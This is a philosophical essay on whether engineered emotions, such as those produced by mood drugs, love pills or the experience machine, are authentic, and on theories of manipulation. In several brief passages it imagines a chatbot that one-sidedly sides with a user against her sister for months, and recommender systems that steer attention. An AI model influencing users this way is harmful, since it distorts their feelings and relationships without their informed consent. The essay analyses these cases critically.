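*Non-exclusivity* means the emotion leaves room for others. A woman can be delighted about a promotion and sad about her sister's breakup on the same afternoon. The delight may mute the sadness for a while, as strong feelings do. But if she has taken something that leaves her incapable of sadness, there is reason to doubt that her delight is authentic.

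*Proportionality* means that the strength of an emotion varies with the importance of its object. People grieve more for a parent than for a stranger they read about in the newspaper. If a pill made someone grieve equally for both, that grief would fail this condition.

*Lack of alienation* is more complicated. Suppose a man who has always lost his temper in traffic takes a drug for some other complaint, and then stays calm when a van cuts him off. He may feel that he is no longer himself, and this feeling counts against the authenticity of his calm. It doesn't if he took the drug to become calmer, because the strangeness then results from his own choice.

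Wasserman and Liao treat each condition as necessary, and an emotion that fails one is less authentic by degree. The conditions also require more than fit. A feeling can suit its object by luck, but responsiveness depends on whether the feeling would change if the facts did. Lack of alienation concerns the person's relation to her past and her choices rather than to the emotion's object, so their account still relies partly on origin and endorsement.

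### The withdrawn job offer

Suppose Dana is offered a job she has wanted for years but feels nothing, because the interviews have worn her out. She takes a pill that makes her glad about the job. Two days later, the company emails her that it has lost its funding and is withdrawing the offer. In one version, her gladness fades as she rereads the email, and she becomes disappointed. In the other, she understands the email but is still glad about the job.

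| Condition | The gladness fades | The gladness stays |
|---|---|---|
| **Responsiveness** | Met, if it fades because of the news. | Not met. |
| **Non-exclusivity** | Met. Disappointment can take its place. | Met only if she can feel disappointed as well. |
| **Proportionality** | Met, if it was about the right strength to begin with. | Not met. She is as glad about a lost job as she was about a real one. |
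| **Lack of alienation** | Met. She chose to change how she felt. | Doubtful. She chose to be glad about a job, not to stay glad without one. |

Dana's gladness has to fade because of the email. If the pill happened to wear off on Wednesday morning, her mood would follow the same course, but the email wouldn't have caused the change. And if the gladness stays on Wednesday, it was probably already unresponsive on Monday, even though the offer was good then and gladness suited it. Dana couldn't have known this on Monday from how she felt. Kraemer holds that an emotion is authentic if the person identifies with it, and so could have called Dana's gladness authentic on Monday, without waiting for the email.

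Non-exclusivity gives a less predictable result. Dana might stay glad about the job and also feel sick about the rent. That would be odd, but her gladness wouldn't be displacing other feelings, so it would fail only on other grounds. She might also say she is glad the company picked her from two hundred applicants. The company did pick her, and that still merits some gladness, but this gladness has a different object and should be smaller.

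Her choice to take the pill normally excuses any strangeness that follows, but it isn't clear that it also excuses gladness that lasts after the job is over. She would not have this excuse if a flatmate had slipped the pill into her tea.

The same verdicts apply to people so cheerful by nature that they would stay glad without the pill, because their gladness would fail the same conditions. Treating the two cases alike is consistent, but it has awkward results. A man may shake at the sight of a small dog he is certain is harmless. His fear doesn't respond to what he knows, yet it is hard to believe the fear isn't his.

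The man's fear of the dog is inauthentic on the account in Salmela's *True emotions* (2014). Salmela analyses authenticity, in the sense that sets a standard for emotions, as coherence between the way an emotion evaluates its object and the person's own justified beliefs and values. The man believes that the dog is harmless, but his fear presents it as dangerous. Salmela treats truth as a separate matter, because a true emotion must represent its object correctly and the object must exist. If Dana hasn't opened Wednesday's email, she is glad about a job that no longer exists. Her gladness isn't true, but it can be authentic because it agrees with everything she has reason to believe. Responsiveness presumably has to work the same way, because people's feelings can't respond to news they haven't heard.

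Salmela doesn't require spontaneity either. Many researchers, following the sociologist Arlie Hochschild, have assumed that emotions managed to suit a job can't be authentic, although workers often experience them as authentic. In *Authenticity and occupational emotions*, Salmela proposes to resolve this paradox by treating authenticity as an ideal of coherence that includes a person's various roles. A nurse who believes in caring for difficult patients may have to work up sympathy for a man who shouts at her, but that sympathy fits her values better than her first irritation did. In the review *True Emotions* (2015), Aguilar Río objects that the examples in Salmela's book are closer to anecdotes than to data, so how often real nurses reach this coherence remains open.

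Coherence between a person's feelings and beliefs can be too easy to achieve. The woman whose chatbot took her side against her sister for six months now feels contempt that is consistent with her beliefs about her sister. If something has gone wrong, the problem is in those beliefs.

A later proposal extends the four conditions to beliefs. A belief is responsive if the person would give it up on meeting good evidence against it in a realistic situation. A student may remember the date of a treaty only because of a memory drug, but her belief passes unless the drug fixed the date so firmly that she wouldn't correct it after reading a reliable book. Proportionality requires her confidence to rise and fall with the evidence. Non-exclusivity requires that a belief not occupy her mind far more than its importance warrants, though she might reasonably think all day about an operation tomorrow.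 Alienation counts against a belief unless it follows from a change she chose, which wouldn't include a brain implant that someone fitted in secret.

The woman's low opinion of her sister might well pass these tests. She might soften as soon as she heard her sister's side. But the chatbot never presents that side, so months go by without anyone finding out whether she would.

### Reasons to feel and reasons to take pills

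Kahane's (2011) *Reasons to Feel, Reasons to Take Pills* covers similar ground without relying on authenticity. Grief hurts, so a bereaved man has a *hedonic* reason to get rid of it, just as he has a reason to take a painkiller for toothache. But his loss also gives him a reason to feel grief, which Kahane calls an *affective* reason. Kahane holds that affective reasons normally take priority. If a holiday could prevent us from grieving for someone we loved, few of us would think it right to go. Affective reasons also don't depend on what the feeling leads people to do. A dying woman can have reason to feel satisfied with her life even if the feeling will never affect anything she does.

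Drugs that lift mood could therefore corrupt someone's emotional life by making him feel good when he has reason to feel bad. Kramer reported that some people on Prozac could see that a situation called for sadness but couldn't feel sad. Kahane also describes a subtler problem, in which a man feels happy when things are going well, but only because of the pill. His happiness *conforms* to his reasons without *responding* to them. If Dana would have felt glad whatever the news, the gladness on Monday merely conformed to the reasons for it.

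Kahane thinks mere conformity has some value. Suppose a man has seen overwhelming evidence for evolution but can't believe in it because of his upbringing. If a pill gave him the belief, he would be right, though not because of the evidence, and this might still be better than staying wrong. Similarly, if some inhibition stops a woman from grieving, artificial grief may be better for her than none. She responds to her loss indirectly, since it is her reason for taking the pill. Kahane therefore sees a possible use for drugs that make people feel worse. We already treat it as an achievement when someone grieves for a childhood loss after years of therapy.

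Reasons to feel an emotion look most like duties when the emotion is a parent's love for a child. *The Right to Be Loved*, a review of Matthew Liao's book, explains that Liao thinks children have a right to be loved because they need love to become adults who can pursue the basic activities of a good life. An obvious objection is that rights imply duties, and nobody can have a duty to love. If the reason is that people can't love at will, a pill that helped them love would weaken the objection. In *Parental Love Pills* (2011), Liao considers drugs that would help parents feel and act more lovingly. He asks whether the resulting love could meet reasonable conditions for authenticity, and whether a parent who took the drugs would be narcissistic or would be treating himself as a mere instrument. He and Wasserman had already argued that people can sometimes use drugs to induce emotions without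 either fault.

A father who feels nothing for his three-month-old daughter might take such a pill. If his love then meets the four conditions, he will worry when she has a fever, he will still be able to resent the four o'clock feeds, and he won't feel the same about every baby in the clinic. Proportionality is harder to apply, because parents don't love children in proportion to their merits, and shouldn't. His love seems to suit her because she is his daughter, and nothing he learned about her character could change that. The charge of narcissism is much weaker if he took the pill for her sake than if he wanted to admire himself as a father.

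The same doubts arise about couples. In *Love by (Someone Else's) Choice*, Lopez-Cantero says critics of love drugs commonly object that enhanced love would lack value or authenticity. Spreeuwenberg (2019), in *Taking the love pill*, joins a dispute about whether a pill could secure the value we place on love for its own sake. A wife presumably wants her husband's love to have something to do with her, and it doesn't if he would have loved whoever was in the room when he took the pill.

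### Manipulators who produce fitting feelings

A commenter on *Authentic Affect* imagined a scientist who plants a device in someone's mind. The person suddenly finds conservative arguments compelling and wants to vote Republican. The vote could be warranted, but most people would think something was wrong. The same difficulty arises for emotions. If the device made a woman angry at her mayor, and the mayor had in fact taken bribes, her anger would be fitting.

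Kahane's distinction answers part of this. If the device would have made her equally angry at an honest mayor, her anger merely conforms to her reasons. If it made her better at noticing corruption, she is responding to what the mayor did, and the device is more like a pair of glasses. A cleverer manipulator could follow the news and switch the anger off if the mayor turned out to be innocent. The anger would then change with the facts, but only because the manipulator was tracking them. To rule this out, we have to require that the anger depend on the woman's own understanding of what the mayor did.

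Beth, whose dean hired brainwashers to make her love her work, can satisfy even that requirement. Philosophy is worth some enthusiasm, and nothing in Mele's story prevents the new Beth from losing interest in a bad argument or crying at a funeral. The brainwashers also made sure that she doesn't feel alienated. Wasserman and Liao could insist that she should have sought the change herself, but then authenticity would depend on how she came to have her feelings rather than on whether they are fitting.

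A better reply is that a feeling can be apt even if the method used to produce it was unacceptable. The woman's anger is apt because of what the mayor did, but that doesn't settle whether anyone may produce it with a device. *The Pharmacological Induction of Emotions* (2008), a blogger's response to Wasserman and Liao, argues that the way someone induces an emotion matters more than whether it is authentic. In its main example, a man lusts after a woman who can tell that he doesn't love her, so he takes a love pill to sleep with her. Even though the love might be real, he has done something shabby. The blogger would welcome drugs that gave a sociopath compassion, even if the compassion was inauthentic at first, and suggests making such treatments public so that they deceive nobody. Publicity would protect the woman, but it wouldn't help a sociopath who had never agreed to the treatment.

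The reply is right, but accepting it means giving up the claim that authenticity is only a matter of fit. Fit is neither sufficient nor necessary for a feeling to be a person's own. Another comment on *Authentic Affect* argued that it isn't necessary, using the example of shyness, which surely belongs to a shy person whether or not it is warranted. Richard answered that your true self is "simply who you should be", so shyness can be an obstacle to it. By that standard, a jealous husband's groundless suspicions are not authentically his, although they may be the most characteristic thing about him.

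Fit also helps little in judging a whole pattern of feelings. Suppose a feed shows a woman only true, infuriating stories. Each burst of anger fits its object and would fade if she learned the story was false. She still spends the year angry, because the feed never shows her anything that would please her. Kahane points out that the world contains far more good and evil than anyone can feel for, so our reasons for feeling something about particular things don't settle what we ought to feel overall. He adds that ethics has no systematic answer to that larger question. Non-exclusivity would count against her anger only if she lost the capacity for other emotions, and she may still have that capacity but little occasion to use it.

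### Moods

Moods are harder to judge by fit because they have no obvious object. If they are about the world as a whole, we need to know what mood fits the world. Kahane notes that happiness can look like moral blindness given the amount of suffering in the world, yet most of us think people should stay cheerful in adversity. He tentatively suggests that good things deserve some priority over bad ones in our feelings, though not in our actions. If he is right, a drug that generally lifted people's moods would push them in the right direction. Someone who gives more weight to reasons for sadness will disagree, and it is hard to see what evidence could settle the argument.

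A mood is easier to judge by its effect on emotions that have objects. Kahane describes moods as broad dispositions that shape more specific emotions. An irritable man hears an insult in a neutral remark, and when his mood lifts he may notice a kindness he would have missed. If a drug lifts his mood in this way, it helps him respond to reasons he already had. Kahane says that whether real drugs do this is partly an empirical question, and the evidence he cites is stronger for their reducing negative emotion than for their increasing positive emotion. One could check whether a patient's new cheerfulness rises and falls with events or stays level whatever happens.

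Natural moods may not do well on that test either. Kahane cites decades of research suggesting that people's usual level of wellbeing depends heavily on innate factors and mostly returns to its earlier level after a lottery win or the death of a spouse. He acknowledges exceptions. People don't get used to constant noise or physical pain, don't always recover fully from severe disability, and close relationships seem to have lasting effects. Still, bereaved people tend to grieve less than they expected to and less than they thought they should. So someone who objects that a pill makes moods unresponsive to events can't assume that the moods it replaced were much more responsive.

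## The view that wellbeing and consent matter more than authenticity

Some philosophers think authenticity is either too unclear a standard for judging whether a feeling may be engineered, or too weak a value to outweigh the good the feeling does. They ask whether the people involved are better off and whether they consented. Brian Earp, Anders Sandberg and Julian Savulescu defend this position in *The Medicalization of Love*. They accept that it may be authentic for a man to be sullen, withdrawn and unloving. But they think that if he and his wife care more about a happy marriage than about authenticity, it is reasonable to let them pursue that marriage by any legal means, including drugs.

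### The experience machine

The hardest case for this view is a machine that people choose to enter and that makes them happy. The American philosopher Robert Nozick described one in *The Experience Machine* (1974). Neuropsychologists stimulate your brain so that you think you are writing a great novel or making a friend, while you float in a tank. In his 1989 version, you would stay for life and forget that you had plugged in, and everyone else could plug in too, so nobody would need you outside. Nozick thought we would refuse because we want to do things, not just feel as if we were doing them. He thought we would still refuse if another machine could first turn us into the sort of person we wanted to be.

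A man in Nozick's experience machine might feel deep love for a wife who doesn't exist. He agreed to this and feels wonderful, so if wellbeing consists in feeling good, he has both consent and wellbeing. Yet most people surveyed would not join him. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* cites one survey in which 84% of participants refused Nozick's original offer and another, with a shorter version, in which 71% refused.

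Nozick's experience machine argument works against theories on which only feelings matter to wellbeing. Another theory is that a person's life goes well when she gets what she wants. Most people want real friends, so on this theory the machine would make them worse off however good they felt. But the theory also implies that the machine would be good for the minority who want to plug in, and many people find that hard to accept too.

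### Reversing the question

In *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* (2010), the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked undergraduates whether they would leave a simulated life. He used three versions of a story in which a stranger explains that, because of a mix-up, your whole life so far has been a computer program, and offers to unplug you. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, 54% chose to leave when the story did not describe their real life, 13% when they were really prisoners in a maximum security jail, and 50% when they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

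De Brigard attributes these results to *status quo bias*, the tendency to prefer things simply because they are already that way. If people refused Nozick's machine mainly because they valued reality, most of the students should have wanted to leave theirs, especially for a life in Monaco. In a later chapter, *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) adds that risk aversion may also influence these choices and points out that people find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life.

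The reversal makes refusals of Nozick's offer weaker evidence that people value reality for its own sake, but it does not show that only feelings matter. An attachment to the status quo would have kept students in the machine, yet about half chose to give up the only life they had known for one they knew nothing about. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that only 13% chose to leave, but that figure comes from the prison version and may show mostly that people don't want to go to prison. The samples were also small. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, gives the size of each group as 24 students, so the results for the Monaco group and the group that knew nothing about their real lives differ by one student.

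Dan Weijers had also tried to reduce the bias by asking people to choose for a stranger who had already spent half of his life in a machine. 55% chose the machine, about 40 percentage points more than had accepted Nozick's offer for themselves. Weijers attributed only 12 of those points to neutralising the status quo, another 12 to choosing for somebody else, and 16 to removing irrelevant factors from the story. Many people who refuse Nozick's machine, for example, say they are worried it will break down, although the story rules this out.

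Students who left De Brigard's machine would also have lost everyone they knew. Weijers tested how much this matters by asking Americans what would be best for them, leaving aside their duties to others. When the machine offered only simulated company, 42% of 140 people said they should accept a permanent place. When the story added that all their friends and family had already gone into separate machines, 68% of 101 people said they should accept. Much of the reason people prefer reality therefore seems to be that their friends and family are there.

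In another experiment, Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the machine with a pill, and the share of people who accepted rose from 29% to 53%. The pill would make people feel far better without changing what they perceived, which makes it a better comparison for most engineered feelings. Nearly half still refused, even though they would have kept their real friends and jobs, perhaps because they wanted their feelings to fit what was happening to them.

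The philosopher Roger Crisp avoids status quo bias by asking us to compare two lives that feel the same. In one, a woman writes a great novel and loves her friends. In the other, she only seems to do these things because a machine gives her the experiences. Most of us think the first life is better. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer reply that we may be giving the first woman moral credit for what she contributes to the world rather than judging how well her life goes for her. Making the two lives equally pleasant also creates a problem. Even someone who is almost sure that only pleasure matters should pick the real life in case something else matters too, since she would lose no pleasure by doing so.

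Defenders of wellbeing and consent can accept Crisp's verdict by counting real friendships and achievements as part of wellbeing. But they would then have to ask whether the man in the tank loves anyone who exists, which is close to the question philosophers who judge feelings by fit already ask.

### Love drugs

The most detailed defence of the view concerns drugs that strengthen love between partners. Savulescu and Sandberg proposed research on them in 2008 and later, with Earp, also defended drugs that would help people fall out of love. Their main reasons were that people in stable relationships tend to live longer, healthier and happier lives, and that brain chemistry affects bonding, at least in animals. For example, certain voles form a pair-bond without mating when scientists inject the hormone oxytocin into their brains.

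In *The Medicalization of Love*, a married couple, John and Lisa, want to communicate better. Their counsellor shows them research suggesting that an oxytocin nasal spray can lower stress and help some couples talk. She explains the risks and screens them both, and they agree to take it during their sessions. The paper compares the spray with the massages and adventures that couples already use to feel closer. If Lisa may book a climbing trip for that purpose, Earp, Sandberg and Savulescu see no clear reason why getting the same chemistry from a spray, in a similar setting, should raise a special moral problem. They add that the spray might even help the couple live by their own values, because people need certain capacities to carry out their plans.

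On the climbing trip, Lisa may see John give his dry gloves to a shivering stranger, which gives her a reason to warm to him that oxytocin by itself can't give. The comparison leaves this out, so the argument is more convincing for a spray that helps John and Lisa listen to each other than for one that Lisa takes alone.

It is also doubtful that current drugs can strengthen attachment, as the argument requires. Herissone-Kelly (2022), in *The Evidence for the Pharmaceutical Strengthening of Attachment*, argues that attachment is a settled disposition to think, feel and act in certain ways towards someone, whereas much of the evidence concerns feelings and behaviour that accompany it. For instance, brain areas rich in oxytocin receptors become more active when people look at photographs of their partners, but Herissone-Kelly thinks the attachment probably explains the activity, rather than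 the reverse. In another experiment, men in committed relationships who had taken oxytocin kept farther away from an attractive female experimenter, but standing back on one occasion does not show that they were more attached to their partners. According to Stanford University Press' *Table of Contents for Love Drugs*, Earp and Savulescu's own book identifies gaps in the research that scientists would need to fill before couples could use oxytocin in this way.

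### Wanting to be loved for oneself

Even if a drug worked perfectly, it might not give people what they want from love. In *Love Troubles* (2015), the philosopher Sven Nyholm objected that Savulescu and his colleagues treat love mainly as a means to other goods, such as health, although most people want it for its own sake. Nyholm argued that part of what we want is to be the origin of our partner's love. A husband's love confirms to his wife that she can inspire devotion by being who she is, and she doesn't get that confirmation if a pill has to produce the devotion.

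Nyholm guesses that a woman would be disappointed to discover that her husband has needed drugs to stay attached to her, and that a woman who had believed this would be pleased to learn it was false. His later paper, *More love troubles* (2024), adds that love that depends on a drug is brittle in one important way, because it would not survive without the prescription.

Hichem Naar replied that love always depends on things other than the beloved, such as good health, music, lighting and weekends away. Spreeuwenberg agrees about these, but thinks Nyholm has a different kind of drug in mind. Wine may make a man more ready to love, but it doesn't make him love Anna rather than Beatrice. Spreeuwenberg therefore distinguishes a pill that restores someone's general capacity to love from one that determines whom he loves.

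Spreeuwenberg applies this to an example from Savulescu and Sandberg. Jack and Gill stay together for the sake of their child, but Jack's depression has kept him from falling in love with Gill. If Prozac lifts the depression and he then falls in love with her, Gill is still the origin of his love, because the drug doesn't direct his feelings towards her. It would be different if Jack fell in love easily with other women and needed a drug only for Gill. Spreeuwenberg suggests that we object to the second kind of pill because we want a partner's commitment to be a continuing choice, which it can't be if a pill determines it. She admits that the line between the two kinds of pill is unclear.

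Emma Gordon, in a 2023 book on human enhancement, argues that Nyholm confuses how someone loves with what caused the love. Nyholm quotes her example of a football match in which Partick Thistle beat Motherwell. They win *in virtue of* scoring more goals, even if a good breakfast helped them to score. Similarly, a man can love his wife in virtue of who she is, even if a drug helped him to love her.

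Nyholm answers that love, unlike winning at football, is not defined by a set of rules. When a woman wants her husband to love her for who she is, she partly means that who she is should have caused his love. Nyholm imagines Cupid shooting a man who happens to be walking near her. The man immediately and sincerely values her for her own sake, but she would surely prefer that he had come to love her by getting to know her. Nyholm adds in a footnote that a football team can also lose its victory for doping.

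Gordon and Nyholm disagree less than they seem to. Gordon grants that an attachment due primarily to a drug might fail Nyholm's conditions, and Nyholm grants that love a drug merely boosted could be almost as valuable as any other love. Nyholm seems right that a wife loses something if her husband can't love her unaided. But this doesn't show that the couple should refuse the drug, because she may prefer assisted love to divorce. A defender of wellbeing and consent can take into account her wish to be loved for herself, which is a good reason to require her consent as well as his.

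### What ordinary people object to

Lantian, Boudesseul and Cova tested what people without philosophical training think of such drugs in *Prescription for Love* (2023). In their story, Paul has been with Sophie for ten years and no longer loves her as he once did. Depending on the version, he takes a new pill or has psychological therapy, and his love returns. Some participants read the story with the roles reversed. In the first study, 186 French and Peruvian students rated how morally justified the decision was on a seven-point scale. The average rating was 2.72 for the pill and 3.62 for therapy.

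The second study involved 693 Americans and made clear that the partner had consented. It also included a version in which the couple simply spent more time together.

| Average rating out of 7 | Pill | Therapy | More time together |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The decision was morally justified** | 4.38 | 4.93 | 5.85 |
| **The love is authentic** | 3.62 | 4.32 | 5.39 |
| **I would do the same** | 3.50 | 4.26 | 5.50 |
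| **Would ban the treatment** | 38.9% | 27.2% | Not asked |

Participants also expected love from the pill to be weaker and shorter-lived than love from therapy. But in a statistical analysis, these beliefs explained less of their disapproval than the belief that the love was inauthentic. This suggests that people value authenticity for its own sake, though the analysis can't rule out that some participants called the love fake because they already disapproved of the pill. In the smaller first study, none of these beliefs reliably explained the difference.

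Therapy fared worse than spending time together, even though it involves no chemicals. Lantian and colleagues think that people may distrust any unusual attempt to engineer love, and that this undermines the comparison between drugs and romantic holidays. The result shows that many people reject the comparison, but they could be inconsistent in doing so, as Earp and his colleagues would argue.

Earp and Savulescu objected that they had never recommended a pill that works by itself. Their 2024 study with Buyukbabani and other colleagues, *Moral Attitudes Toward Pharmacologically Assisted Couples Therapy*, compared how 288 people in the UK judged the original pill and one that was only "fairly reliable" and depended partly on the user's motivation. That small change raised both moral approval and the perceived authenticity of the love. A third version, in which two parents take a drug during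 couples therapy and have to work on their marriage afterwards, was rated much higher than the original pill. Its description was also longer and gave the couple better reasons to stay together, so the drug's role can't explain the whole difference. Still, people seem to object less when the couple's own efforts help bring the love back.

### When the influence changes the answers

Earp, Sandberg and Savulescu retell a story in which a psychiatrist asks a patient how her antidepressant is working. She says it is working great: she is still married to the same alcoholic, but "now he's tolerable". She presumably agreed to take the drug, and she feels better. But the drug may have relieved the unhappiness that would have led her to leave him. The three philosophers respond that medicine should accompany changes in people's circumstances, not replace them. This is sensible, but it means judging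 her situation by something other than how satisfied she is with it.

An influence that changes both what satisfies a person and what she will agree to can produce the contentment and consent that are supposed to justify it. Beth, whose dean had her brainwashed into loving work, is now content and would gladly approve of what he did. Status quo bias also makes approval less reliable as evidence. If De Brigard is right, many of his students would have stayed in the machine simply because they imagined already being there. Anyone who uses this bias to dismiss refusals of Nozick's offer should therefore also be cautious about the approval of people who have long lived with a drug or a chatbot.

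The natural remedy is to require consent beforehand. This rules out the dean, who never asked, and allows John and Lisa, who agreed before their first dose. It works less well for gradual influences. The woman whose chatbot sided with her against her sister agreed at the start to talk to a program about her day. She never agreed to six months of growing contempt, and if the company asked her now, the contempt would affect her answer. Asking her every week wouldn't solve the problem, because the previous weeks would already have influenced each answer. Researchers who try to score AI systems that alter their users' preferences face a mathematical version of the same problem.

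Gordon recommends that people consult a trained "enhancement counsellor" before they change themselves. A counsellor could help here because the chatbot hasn't influenced her. She might ask the woman whether she still sees her sister and whether she could go a month without the chatbot. But if the woman replied that she was happier without her sister, the counsellor could disagree only by relying on a view of wellbeing that doesn't depend on people's own satisfaction.

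## What separates manipulation from acceptable influence

Even if the woman is happier without her sister, her chatbot may have wronged her by the way it changed her feelings. People often call this kind of influence manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of Irving, who wants Tonya to do something and has failed to persuade her with reasons. He could charm her, exaggerate the advantages, make her feel guilty, nag her, threaten to sulk, or play on one of her fears until she gives in. These are everyday tactics, far milder than what the dean did to Beth.

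Irving neither forces Tonya nor honestly persuades her. A man who wears a good suit to a job interview also uses neither force nor honest persuasion, but hardly anyone would call him a manipulator. A theory of manipulation has to explain how the two cases differ.

### Hidden influence

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence, which the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Suppose you love martinis but shouldn't drink, and your friends openly parade the best ones in front of you. If you give in, they have tempted you, but you knew what they were doing and could take it into account. Now suppose other friends hear that you plan to spend the evening drinking, and share articles about the calories in alcohol where they know you will see them. You stay sober and agree that it was the better choice. Susser and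 colleagues think only the second group manipulated you, because they secretly steered a decision you thought was your own.

Their account works best for targeted advertising. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on a leaked Facebook document about detecting when teenagers felt stressed, useless or like failures. Facebook called the report misleading and denied that the detection was a tool for targeting advertisements. If an advertiser did use it to target teenagers, a fourteen-year-old would not know why the advertisement had appeared at that moment.

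But some manipulation is open. In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk borrows the example of Janice, who has booked a trip to New York. Her father thinks the city is dangerous and tells her all weekend that he and her mother will be sick with fear if she goes. Janice can see what he is doing, but she feels so guilty that she cancels. Klenk's own example is Zaire, an online marketing expert who is about to turn thirty. She knows exactly why she keeps seeing advertisements for baby products, yet she begins to doubt her lack of interest in having children.

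Susser and colleagues would reply that someone in Janice's position either couldn't resist, in which case her father coerced her, or could have resisted and acted for a bad reason. Neither description seems right, because Janice had a real choice and her father still influenced her in a way most people would resent. This matters for AI companions because Tomas knows his chatbot is a program and may also know that a company profits from his loyalty. If manipulation had to be hidden, telling users these things would be enough to prevent it.

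### Bypassing reason

An older idea is that manipulators bypass their targets' reason. This fits subliminal advertising as people imagine it, where a message flashes by too quickly to notice and makes someone buy a Coke. But if "bypass" means avoiding reasoning altogether, the definition excludes all of Irving's tactics, because Tonya can think about everything he does. If it means any influence other than argument, it also covers acceptable influence, such as wearing a suit to an interview or asking a child how she would feel if someone took *her* toy.

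The philosopher Massimo Renzo has a more promising version, in which manipulators use people's ability to respond to reasons and deliberately make them respond badly. Janice's father relies on the fact that she loves her parents and takes their distress seriously. The woman with the chatbot also reasoned about her sister, night after night, from a one-sided set of facts. But Renzo's definition requires somebody to interfere intentionally, and perhaps nobody did in her case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry raises another difficulty for such theories, which must specify whether the relevant reasons are the ones a person thinks she has or the ones she really has.

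### Leading people away from an ideal

In 1996 Robert Noggle proposed that beliefs, desires and emotions each have an ideal. Beliefs should be true, desires should aim at what we have reason to want, and emotions should suit the situation. In his view, a manipulator tries to move one of these away from its ideal. Shakespeare's Iago does this when he makes Othello furious with his faithful wife.

Noggle included an ideal for attention, which people violate when they dwell on something that matters little to the choice in front of them. The woman whose feed shows her only true, infuriating stories feels fitting anger at each one, but under Noggle's theory the fault can lie in how much of her attention they take up.

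Philosophers disagree about whose ideals determine whether influence is manipulative. Noggle used the influencer's own view of whether the resulting state was faulty. By that standard, Janice's father isn't manipulating her, because he sincerely believes she ought to feel guilty. The standard is also hard to apply to a chatbot, which may have no opinion about what anyone should feel. Other philosophers use an objective standard, which avoids both problems but requires someone to decide which feelings are appropriate.

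Nagging is a counterexample to the 1996 theory under either standard. Suppose a teenager asks for a new phone forty times, and his mother buys it. She is weary, but she has no false beliefs or inappropriate emotions. In *Manipulation*, Noggle (2025) defends a broader theory on which manipulators induce mistakes. One such mistake is acting against one's better judgment (akrasia), and Noggle thinks pressure works by producing it. That may be true of the mother. But she may instead have judged correctly that a peaceful evening was worth the price of a phone. In that case she made no mistake, yet the nagging seems no less manipulative.

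### Indifference to reasons

On Klenk's definition, you manipulate someone if you aim to make him do, think or feel something and choose your method without caring whether it reveals any reasons he may have for it. Klenk first called this carelessness, but in *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024) he renamed it indifference, because "careless" suggested someone lazy, whereas manipulators like Iago plan meticulously. He compares manipulation to what Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true.

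This definition fits a system that recommends videos. The system may pick the next video because similar viewers kept watching, regardless of whether this viewer has any reason to watch it. The definition also covers Janice's father if he chose his words only for their effect.

Klenk's theory also classes many other kinds of influence as manipulation. Klenk accepts that a father who gets his toddler into a coat by turning it into a race is manipulating her. He treats manipulation as a neutral term and suspects that parents' manipulation of young children is often permissible. A harder example is a politician who gives voters sound arguments only because she has calculated that sound arguments will win. Klenk counts her as a manipulator. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that explained a tax form correctly would be manipulating its user if it had learned to explain things well only because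 people approved of good explanations. Klenk acknowledges that the theory could label too many AI systems manipulative.

Indifference is therefore better treated as a warning sign of manipulation than as proof of it. Nothing in an indifferent method protects people from being led astray, but we still need something like Noggle's ideals to judge whether they were. The politician's voters ended up with good reasons, while the woman with the chatbot may have ended up with contempt that her sister doesn't deserve.

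### Frightening people about a real danger

Suppose a flood warden bangs on doors at two in the morning, shouting that the dam is about to fail and describing what the last flood did to a neighboring village. He frightens people on purpose. Some of them would have gone back to bed if he had calmly read out the water level.

A speaker who frightens people about a real danger hasn't manipulated them if his purpose is obvious, the fear suits the danger, and he chose his words to make them grasp how serious it is. The fear helps them respond to a reason they really have. Graphic pictures of what smoking does to the lungs can work the same way, even for smokers who already know the statistics.

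The warden would be manipulating the villagers if the dam were sound and he frightened them out of their houses to rob them, because their fear would be baseless. He would also be manipulating them if the dam would hold for two days and he said that their children would drown within the hour, because their fear would be too strong. In a third case, the dam really is failing, but the warden sells sandbags and would have told the same story whatever its condition. Klenk would call this manipulation, but on Noggle's account it isn't, because the villagers feel what they should. They might think less of the warden if they found out, but they would still be glad of the warning.

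### When manipulation is wrong

Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong. Most would let an interrogator manipulate a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. Many accept a presumption against manipulation that other considerations can outweigh or cancel, as when a theatre audience has come to have its emotions played on.

It is harder to say what justifies the presumption against manipulation. Harm can't be the whole explanation, because manipulation can benefit the person manipulated. Suppose Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into sticking to her decision. He has helped her, and arguably supported her autonomy too, but an honest way would have been better. Philosophers influenced by Kant say that the manipulator treats a person as a device to operate. Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is wrong only when it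 infringes some other right. Cohen (2025) denies that it is inherently bad. For him, manipulation includes using non-rational means to calm another person's insecurities so that the two can get along, and we would hardly want people to stop doing that.

Patricia Greenspan's suggestion that wrongful manipulation violates the terms of a relationship, and that those terms vary, is more useful for AI. Someone who asks a chatbot to play a jealous lover in a story has invited it to work on her feelings, but she hasn't done so when she asks it whether to forgive her sister.

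### Systems without intentions

Even humans sometimes manipulate others without realizing it. Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty, which seems to be why she gives them, though she never consciously intends this. Marcia Baron argues that to count as manipulating someone, it is enough to aim at getting what you want from them and be reckless about how you get it.

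Software may lack aims. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), a post by philosophers who think machines can manipulate, describes a hypothetical Instagram engineer who builds an algorithm to show users whatever interests them. The algorithm learns to show extremist videos alongside gun advertisements, because both fascinated and horrified users keep watching. The engineer did not foresee this, so it seems wrong to say that the engineer manipulated the users.

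If manipulation doesn't require intention, it must require more than influencing people by bypassing their reason. Suppose Daniel, three months sober, sees a stranger in a restaurant who looks like his former drinking partner. He is overwhelmed by a desire to get drunk, though the stranger has done nothing to him. The post adds that the influence must help to explain why the feature that causes it is there. The algorithm shows extremist videos partly because they hold people's attention by bypassing their reason, but the effect on Daniel doesn't explain why the stranger looks as he does.

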